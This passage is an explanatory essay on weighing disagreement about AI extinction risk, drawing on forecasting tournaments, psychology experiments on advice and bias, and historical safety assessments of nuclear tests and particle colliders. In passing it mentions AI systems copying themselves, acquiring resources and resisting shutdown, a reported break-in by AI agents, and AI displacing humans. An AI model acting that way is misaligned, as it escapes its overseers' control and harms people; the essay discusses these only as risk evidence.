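The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction. Among the top fifth of each group, the median estimates for 2100 were 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though the latter figure comes from only five people. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody has established that they are. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters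 scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community who have discussed forecasts together a lot.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, doubted that the two sides had really engaged with each other on AI. He said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over the 59 questions. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

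Scott Alexander quotes McCluskey at length in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to between 20% and 25% after reading the results. He didn't go lower mainly because the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, were ones Alexander had heard before and thought bad. Under the independence requirement, he would not be allowed to discount the sceptics for that reason, because whether their arguments are bad is part of the disagreement.

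### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a second project, which covered only AI and brought together people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The sceptical group had eleven members, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group had eleven domain experts. The organisers found these experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

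Both sides forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, or by about 8% in log odds. Some of that change came from outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

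The participants seem to have listened, since members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence against the idea that the disagreement lasts because people haven't understood each other. But the 22 participants were chosen for holding opposite views, so they were probably harder to persuade than a researcher who hasn't made up her mind.

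Scientists in other fields who work with their opponents don't often win each other over either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of these scholars had new experiments to argue about, while the AI forecasters had no experiment that could show what happens in 2100.

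### The questions that would have moved them

The organisers also asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Most had to have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, and a no would reassure the worried group. But a typical pair from opposite sides gave estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

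Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose the example researcher, at 0.1%, and her colleague, at 10%, both think there is a 20% chance that testers will find these abilities by 2030. If testers find them, her estimate will rise to 0.4% and his to 18%. If they don't, hers will fall to 0.025% and his to 8%. Weighted by those chances, each person's two figures average out to the present estimate. The gap between them would be 17.6 points if testers find the abilities and about 8 if they don't, and its weighted average is 9.9 points, the same as the gap now.

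If two people give the same probabilities to the possible answers to a question, they can't expect learning the answer to bring their estimates of extinction risk closer on average, at least in percentage points. For that, they need a question on which their forecasts differ. Such questions were scarce, because the two sides in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about what AI would do in the short term.

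The worried participants' best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them, but theoretical arguments rarely did. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, though breaking into a company's computers isn't the same as an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown. Progress on many AI capabilities, though often debated, was not a strong crux for either side.

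Another informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only if something important has come to light. Another possible explanation is that people tend to believe what their friends believe.

### How much depends on the long run

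The sceptics were not sceptical about AI itself. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next:

- how long it would take for AI to become far more capable than people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
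- whether killing every human would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 among worried participants and 2450 among sceptics.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. These forecasts covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause at least one of these was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about when things will go wrong and how badly. We can't tell how much of it comes from timing alone, because the organisers lengthened the period and widened the list of outcomes in the same question.

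The sceptics' 0.12% is almost the same as the example researcher's own figure, but it covers less. Unlike hers, it stops at 2100 and leaves out disempowerment if humanity's population and economy survive it. The sceptics also put the chance of a bad future at 30%. Some of those futures fall short of extinction or disempowerment, but her 0.1% fits the sceptics' view only if no more than one in 300 involves either. If she means her estimate to cover everything that "extinction or disempowerment" covers, she is far more confident than the sceptics are.

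Many of the sceptics also found their own estimates of the risk worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When deciding how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing global disasters, both the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament gave the largest share to AI.

The two groups in the 2023 project started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so a claim that humanity will rapidly go extinct needs unusually good evidence. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought that people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than they are. The worried group was also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps. Hearing the other side's case doesn't settle which starting point is right, and a permissivist might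 say that both are reasonable.

So if the example researcher's colleague still puts the risk at 10% after months of conversation, neither of them can conclude that the other hasn't listened. They may do better to ask what each of them would have expected before hearing any argument about AI, and why. Those expectations could still have formed for bad reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open the possibility that some of the disagreement has nothing to do with evidence.

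### An audience that changed its mind in an hour

Newcomers to the subject can change their minds much faster. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end.

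About 180 people came, and 89 of them filled in the survey both before and after. The median answer in this self-selected audience rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because most people didn't change their answer, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs.

How much people changed their estimates of the risk depended on how much they already knew. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. This fits the institute's two projects, where people who already had considered opinions mostly kept them.

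Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and they acknowledge that people who have just heard someone argue for danger may feel pressure to report more of it, even anonymously. The survey also asked people to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so some may have been estimating the risk of a future they didn't expect. The lack of a matching evening with a sceptical speaker is a bigger problem. If newcomers had left that evening less worried by a similar amount, the result would mostly have shown that a good talk can sway people. The example researcher can reasonably give less weight to a colleague who took his 10% from one lecture, but she should also ask whether her own view came from a single talk on the other side.

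### Who forecast better

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-run questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, compares these answers with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The percentages below are the probabilities each group had given to what happened.

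| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are weaker evidence for the experts than they look, because much the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Treated as a single event, to which the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, they favour the experts' forecasts by only about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

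The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Both groups had also predicted far too much capture of carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so they may have been more accurate on AI partly because it happened to be the field that moved fast.

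Neither group was reliably more accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that present trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so the example researcher has a practical reason to consider other people's estimates on questions of this kind.

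### What a record on near questions can show about extinction

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they may also have underestimated the risk of extinction. That risk is the chance that powerful AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone if it does, and underestimating progress mainly affects the first number. Correcting it would barely change the estimate of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who had already given powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they raised that to 100% and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

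The timing of advanced AI could matter more for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. In a survey afterwards, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be cheap AI able to do any human job. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before. An earlier arrival could add more risk by leaving less time to make the systems safe, but that won't much persuade someone who doubts that they would be dangerous.

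The benchmark results could still count indirectly against the superforecasters. If they misjudged AI progress because they assume that things change slowly, and they think extinction unlikely for the same reason, then the assumption's failure on AI progress is some reason to doubt it on extinction. That reason is modest, because the assumption worked well on most of the other questions, where little changed or trends continued.

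The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations were all close to zero. With only 38 questions and so little difference in accuracy between the groups, the institute could have missed a weak connection, but neither side can use these results as evidence that the better forecasters agree with it.

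The example researcher may have a better record on AI progress than either group. If she predicted in 2022 that AI would reach gold level at the Olympiad by 2025, that would be good evidence that she understands how fast systems improve. It would be weak evidence about whether much more capable systems will pursue harmful goals or whether people will be able to stop them, which is mostly what she and her colleague disagree about. The next large set of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, and the institute plans to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ in how worried they are about extinction.

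## Experiments on advice, overconfidence and interest

Nobody can measure how accurate the example researcher's 0.1% estimate is. But psychologists have tested how well people take account of another person's estimate, judge how sure to be, and put aside an interest in the answer, all of which she has to do to hold hers. Most of the participants were students or members of the public doing short tasks for small sums, and none of them was judging the danger of their own AI research. How far the results apply to her depends on how closely her situation resembles theirs.

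### How people use other people's estimates

In the standard experiment on advice, a person estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees someone else's estimate and may revise her own. Psychologists measure how much of the way she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it. When she and her adviser are equally good judges, the best weight is usually 0.5. Most people give less, and Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) call this tendency egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*. A meta-analysis of 129 samples, with 17,296 participants, found an average weight of 0.39, though the true figure may be lower because of publication bias.

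Moving 39% of the way from 0.1% to 10% would take the example researcher to about 4% on the ordinary scale, or to 0.6% if the move is measured in log odds. If she hears her colleague's estimate and stays at 0.1%, she gives him less weight than the average participant gave an adviser, who was usually a stranger communicating by computer. The only justification would be that her 0.1% already took views like his into account.

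If everyone gave the other person's estimate a weight of 0.39, they would lose little accuracy compared with weighting the two equally. When two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, giving the other person's estimate a weight w leaves (1 − w)² + w² of the original error variance, which is 50% at equal weights and 52% at 0.39. But Soll and Larrick (2009) point out that people mainly revise either by averaging the two estimates or by choosing one of them. Someone who keeps her own estimate 61 times in 100 and adopts the other person's 39 times also has an average weight of 0.39, but she gains no accuracy unless she can tell which estimate is better. Soll and Larrick compared the two strategies under a range of conditions and were surprised to find averaging more effective.

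Underweighting advice reduces accuracy more when there are more advisers. *Exploiting the wisdom of others* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) reports that people give a set of advisers about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight. If eight independent advisers together get the 39% weight that a single adviser usually gets, the result has three and a half times the error variance of weighting all nine estimates equally. People don't seem to do this because they are unaware that larger groups are more accurate. In the experiments in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009), participants rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones.

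People also give least weight to the opinions that differ most from their own. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky (2007) gave participants two, four or eight opinions and found that they greatly discounted the ones far from their own. Leaving out extreme opinions can be sensible, but these participants judged how extreme an opinion was by its distance from their own first guess. A capabilities researcher who thinks extinction very unlikely and does the same will listen to a colleague who puts the risk at 0.5% and dismiss one who puts it at 10%, while a safety researcher who puts it at 50% will dismiss both.

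These results may not carry over exactly to judgements about extinction. When participants had no information about the adviser, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer but 0.55 on uncertain or subjective ones, such as stock forecasts. The risk of extinction is very uncertain, so people might take more advice on it than the overall average suggests. But AI researchers are more likely to have built a career on their view than people forecasting a stock, which might make them take less advice.

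Discounting advice may also be a good habit outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that participants would earn more by taking more advice, but that in everyday life trusting people too much can have very bad results. A colleague who wants the field to slow down has something to gain from being believed, as does a manager who wants a training run to go ahead, but the typical adviser in an experiment does not.

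The experimenters' description of an adviser strongly affected how much weight participants gave the advice. The average weight was 0.48 for advisers presented as good, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those presented as poor. A researcher who first hears a colleague described as "a doomer" or "an industry person" may therefore discount his estimate before she learns how he reached it.

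Agreement can also mislead people. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) argue in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* that people undervalue independent opinions when these conflict, yet gain confidence from agreement even when the opinions depend on one another. They can therefore be more confident in their less accurate judgements. A pretraining team whose members all think the work is safe has this sort of agreement, and so does a safety group whose members all put the risk of extinction at 20%.

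### Error ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists test whether people know how much they know by asking for ranges instead of single numbers. A participant might give a range that she is 98% sure contains the length of the Nile. If she is well calibrated, about 2% of the true answers will fall outside her ranges. The US Climate Change Science Program (2008) reviewed such experiments in a draft report and gave miss rates from 5% to 50%. Ranges that should have contained half of the true answers typically contained between 20% and 40%. Weather forecasters are a well-known exception. They have years of practice in stating probabilities and finding out the next day what happened.

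Physicists, who unlike students guessing the length of a river have expertise and reputations to lose, have also been overconfident about their published measurements. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) found that the reported uncertainties in historical measurements and recommended values of the fundamental constants consistently understated the real errors. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had errors outside their 98% ranges, when about 2% would be expected. In seven other sets of estimates, that share ran from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

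Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He divided the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity by their combined standard uncertainty. If scientists' errors followed a bell curve and they had judged its width correctly, ratios above three would be rare and ratios above five would almost never occur.

| Measurements | Differ by more than 2 | More than 3 | More than 5 |
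|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Several laboratories measuring the same thing | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Bailey found that scientists were good at judging the size of their typical errors but underestimated the chance of large ones. Some large errors are plain mistakes. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 units, give or take 0.82, when the true value was about 31. Others come from causes that nobody considered. Physicists ran a large particle collider near Geneva for five years before they learned that current leaking from a local railway line was disturbing its magnets.

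This matters to the example researcher because her 0.1% estimate concerns a rare and very large failure, the kind that scientists judge worst. Suppose that arguments like hers are wrong 7% of the time, as the particle physicists' ranges were, and that the risk in those cases is her colleague's 10%. Those cases alone would add 0.7 percentage points to the risk, seven times her whole estimate. If such arguments were wrong 14% of the time, they would add 1.4 points.

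Those figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how often arguments of this kind fail. A physical constant also differs from a forecast, and being 99.9% sure isn't always overconfident. A passenger can be surer than that of landing safely because millions of flights have done so, but the researcher in the example has no such record.

We can't tell from overconfidence alone whether her estimate is too high or too low. But the true risk can be at most 0.1 percentage points below her estimate and could be many points above it, so being less sure of her reasoning will usually raise her estimate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 99% should lower that estimate for the same reason. It is less clear how a colleague's estimate of 10% should change. He should certainly treat the figure as uncertain, and if he would be astonished to learn that a well-informed judge put the risk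 at 1%, his range is probably too narrow as well.

Good calibration in one area may not extend to another. Bailey examined the six national laboratories that had reported the most comparisons of measurement standards. Large disagreements between them were far less common than elsewhere on physical standards such as length and mass, but about as common as elsewhere on chemical questions, such as the amount of mercury in a salmon. Similarly, a researcher who knows from experience how far to trust her predictions about a training run could still misjudge how far to trust her predictions about extinction.

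### How a role changes private judgement

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can speak for one side of a question and then judge it impartially. They divided 112 people, with an average age of 24, into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was really worth. An agent earned an extra $3 if this estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had given the company.

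The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. That gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect for a role that the experimenters had assigned that day. Since the agents lost money for inaccurate valuations, they probably believed their private figures.

The agents also underestimated how much their role had affected their valuations. The sellers' agents thought it had raised theirs by $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups' valuations.

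Moore and his co-authors had expected agents with more money at stake to be more biased, but they found no clear difference between agents who were paid a flat fee, shared in the client's result, or hoped for future business from the client. With only nine or ten agents on each side under each arrangement, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even agents with no financial reason to favour their clients did so.

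A second experiment of the same size, with a flat fee for all agents, produced a gap of $5.2 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed to favour them less, though the difference could have been due to chance. The agents could also bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' value. The bet was taken by 57% of agents, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

Professionals did better, but their judgement was still affected. The same researchers gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest firms, though nine of the auditors later withdrew. The researchers asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. This was a mild test, with no real client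 and a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". Years of experience made no difference to the result.

In most respects, the example researcher's role should influence her more than the participants' roles influenced them. She chose it, has had it for years, and her friends probably share it. She would lose much more than $3 if her work turned out to be dangerous, and nobody will pay her for being accurate about extinction. But the experimenters picked questions with no clear answer and gave participants little time to learn about them, whereas she can study the arguments for as long as she likes. Also, a pretraining researcher's job is to train models, which doesn't normally require her to argue that they are safe. If she has defended her company in public, her position is closer to that of the agents.

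Worried researchers have roles too. A safety researcher's career may depend on the danger being real, and he has probably argued many times that it is. If he works for an AI company, his salary and shares give him a financial reason to think the danger is small, but his team exists because people think it is large. The experiments give him no grounds for assuming that the financial incentive outweighs the other influences or cancels them out.

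Combining the two sides' estimates worked well in these experiments. The buyers' and sellers' agents were badly biased, but the midpoint between their average valuations was $13.7 million in one experiment and $13.9 million in the other, close to the professors' $14 million. The biases nearly cancelled because the experimenters had set up two opposite roles of about equal strength. Nobody has arranged that in AI, so an average of estimates from people who build AI systems and people who warn about them may still be biased, and it is hard to say in which direction.

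### Seeing bias in other people

People with a conflict of interest often don't notice it. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) explain this with what they call "moral seduction theory". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has described something similar in his own behaviour.

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people see more bias in others than in themselves. The researchers described eight common biases in neutral words to 24 Stanford students, and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.3 and the average American 6.8. The gap was smaller when another 30 students compared themselves with their classmates (5.1 against 5.9), and 76 travellers at San Francisco airport also rated themselves as less biased than the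 people around them. But on average, neither the second group of students nor the travellers rated themselves as less prone than others to procrastination or fear of public speaking. Pronin, Lin and Ross think this is because people notice those failings in themselves, whereas a bias feels like seeing things as they are.

In a further study, 91 students rated themselves on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 87% rated themselves better than the average student. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Of those who had rated themselves better than average, only 24% agreed that an objective measure would rate them lower, while 63% thought their ratings were accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of them were no doubt right, but they couldn't all be, since only half of any group is above its median.

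In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a fake test of social intelligence, and one of each pair was told that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the one with the high score thought the test more valid. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the score's influence on their partner's opinion of the test at 4.3 and its influence on their own opinion at 3.6. The difference came mainly from the high scorers, who could see that a bad result had lowered their partner's opinion of the test but were less ready to see that a good result had raised their own.

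AI researchers make the same accusations against each other. Capabilities researchers say that safety researchers need a catastrophe to justify their funding, and safety researchers say that owning company shares keeps people from seeing the danger. Each side may well be right about the other. The independence requirement lets a researcher discount a colleague's view for a well-known bias, but she should then apply the same discount to her own view because of her own interest, and the blind spot makes it likely that she won't. However, these surveys measured how people see bias, so they can't show how biased she is, and someone who thinks she is less biased than a colleague is sometimes correct.

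### Remedies

Two popular remedies for bias did badly in these experiments. Paying the agents for accuracy didn't remove their bias, and only a quarter of the Stanford students who were told about a bias they had just shown accepted that they had shown it. The example researcher therefore has little reason to feel safer from bias because they have read about motivated reasoning or sincerely want to be right.

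Considering the opposite works better. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume that their first answer was wrong and to answer again. Edward Vul and Hal Pashler got a similar benefit by waiting before asking again. Averaging a person's two answers improved accuracy about half as much as averaging two people's answers. Asking again straight away doesn't help, because people stick to what they have just said.

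The example researcher could try this in an afternoon. She would suppose that her work had contributed to a catastrophe, write the most plausible account of how it happened, and make a new estimate in light of it. Her job, reading and friends would still influence the second estimate, so it can correct carelessness in the first more easily than it can correct a bias that affects both.

Psychologists have also tried to widen people's ranges. One method is to give people a range and ask how likely it is to contain the answer, instead of asking them to produce a range. A contributor to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, lists several such experiments and concludes that no mathematical correction will work consistently, but that some psychological corrections might help a lot.

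Imagining the same argument in another field may expose a bias that introspection misses. George Loewenstein, an economist and psychologist, heard people object to a hospital's new rules on conflicts of interest and wondered whether their objections would seem as ridiculous if they appeared to be about another field. He and his colleagues later tested doctors and financial planners, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that they found motivated bias in both groups, with stronger patterns among the planners. A capabilities researcher can ask whether she would accept her own argument from a virologist who wanted to make a pathogen more infectious, and a safety researcher can ask whether he would accept his from someone raising money to prevent an unfamiliar disaster.

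When people record their estimates before seeing anyone else's, the estimates stay independent and are more useful when combined. But recording an estimate can also make a person less willing to change it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue that a person's own prior opinion is one of the main obstacles to using other people's opinions well, and that she might do better to suspend judgement until she has seen theirs.

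Researchers can avoid this by having someone else combine their estimates. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though they had the same feedback about accuracy in both cases. So the example researcher and her colleagues could each write down a number and their reasons, agree on a pooling rule, and give the numbers to someone who hasn't contributed one.

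## Earlier scientists who had to judge whether their own work was dangerous

On several occasions, physicists and biologists have had to judge whether their own work could cause a catastrophe. They had far more at stake than the participants in experiments on bias, and in some cases we now know, with certainty or close to it, whether they were right.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might get hot enough to fuse hydrogen nuclei in air and water into helium. The fear was that this fusion would release more heat and cause more fusion until the reaction had consumed the whole atmosphere (Hackaday, 2023). The people building the bomb judged this danger themselves. Teller worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski, and Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, also concluded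 that the atmosphere would not ignite.

The physicists compared how fast a burning region of air gains energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it loses energy, mainly as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that any two nuclei that touched would react. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but reaching the temperatures where it was smallest would have taken bombs far bigger than any then planned.

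LA-602, the report that sets out this argument, dates from 1946, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The first bomb was tested the year before, so whoever approved the test relied on earlier calculations. The report also mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and it calls for further work.

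Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, seems to have thought that a real risk remained. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked into this story and says in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that nothing in LA-602 could have produced such a number. He asked Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". The example researcher's 0.1%, or her colleague's 10%, may have no better basis.

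Hundreds of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere have not ignited it. Physicists have a better reason to think the fear of ignition unfounded. They understand how hot air loses energy, and the calculation predicted no ignition even on assumptions that made it more likely.

### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos got another prediction badly wrong in the Castle Bravo test, a hydrogen bomb explosion at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The designers expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

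The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to take part in the explosion and lithium-7 to do almost nothing, but fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7, and this supplied much more fuel for fusion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls this a failure of the model. The designers understood the physics in general but left out a reaction that provided most of the energy.

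LA-602's calculation about the atmosphere left more room for error than the Bravo prediction, so the physicists were not merely lucky. The Bravo designers were predicting the most likely yield, so wrongly ignoring a reaction could make their prediction far too low. LA-602 started from reactions stronger than anyone expected, so it already allowed for many such mistakes. Most estimates of the risk from AI, high or low, are more like the Bravo prediction, because they give what someone thinks likely rather than a limit that would hold even if the main assumptions were too optimistic.

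### Particle colliders

In 1999 a letter writer asked in *Scientific American* whether the RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven in New York, might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied and raised another possibility, a strangelet, which is a hypothetical clump of matter that might turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but his comments brought a surge of questions from journalists.

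Brookhaven's director chose four physicists, including Wilczek, to assess the danger. They reported that theory "firmly excluded" a strangelet catastrophe and that there was no reason for delay. A group at the European laboratory CERN, which planned similar experiments, also concluded that the collider was safe.

Both groups offered evidence from nature as well as theory. Cosmic rays have been causing violent collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon and the stars are still there. The Brookhaven panel used this to calculate upper limits on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. The limit was 1 in 5 billion, 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 10,000, depending on the assumptions. The panel wrote that even the two weaker limits left "a comfortable margin of error".

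Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. He later guessed that the panel had done so because the Moon's survival looked like overwhelming evidence of safety. On the panel's most cautious assumptions, if the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e^(−10,000), or practically zero. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

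The panel withdrew the phrase after Kent's criticism and said that the theoretical arguments were enough without the limits. Kent accepts that this may be defensible, but points out that the public had heard a different argument. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for new authorisation for the experiments, and in 2003 its website still offered the original version of the report.

The CERN group's main upper limit on the risk was 1 in 50 million. Kent multiplied this by the six billion people then alive and got an expected 120 deaths. He thought nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of the CERN group called the multiplication "absurd". Kent also compared the group's limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one in a million risk per year of killing about five people. Applying the same standard to six billion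 people gives a maximum acceptable risk of roughly one in a million billion per year.

All these figures are upper limits, so they don't show that there was any danger. Kent says the risk was exactly zero if present theory is correct. The RHIC started up in 2000 without harm, as nearly all physicists expected. They were probably right about the danger, although some of the reasons they gave the public were bad.

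### The chance that a safety argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues turned this problem into a formula. Suppose that a report gives an argument that some experiment is safe. The argument is either sound or flawed, so a catastrophe could happen in one of two ways, and the total risk is the sum of their probabilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe and sound) + P(catastrophe and flawed)

The probability of two things both being true is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. So the formula becomes:

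total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

A safety report tells the reader only the risk if its argument is sound. Say that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The total is

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

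or about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance of a flaw may be even higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The CERN group's argument about strangelets took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be about 3 in 1,000. Even Kent's paper contained a mistake, a doubling of one of the Brookhaven panel's limits, which he corrected in 2015 after a reader asked about it.

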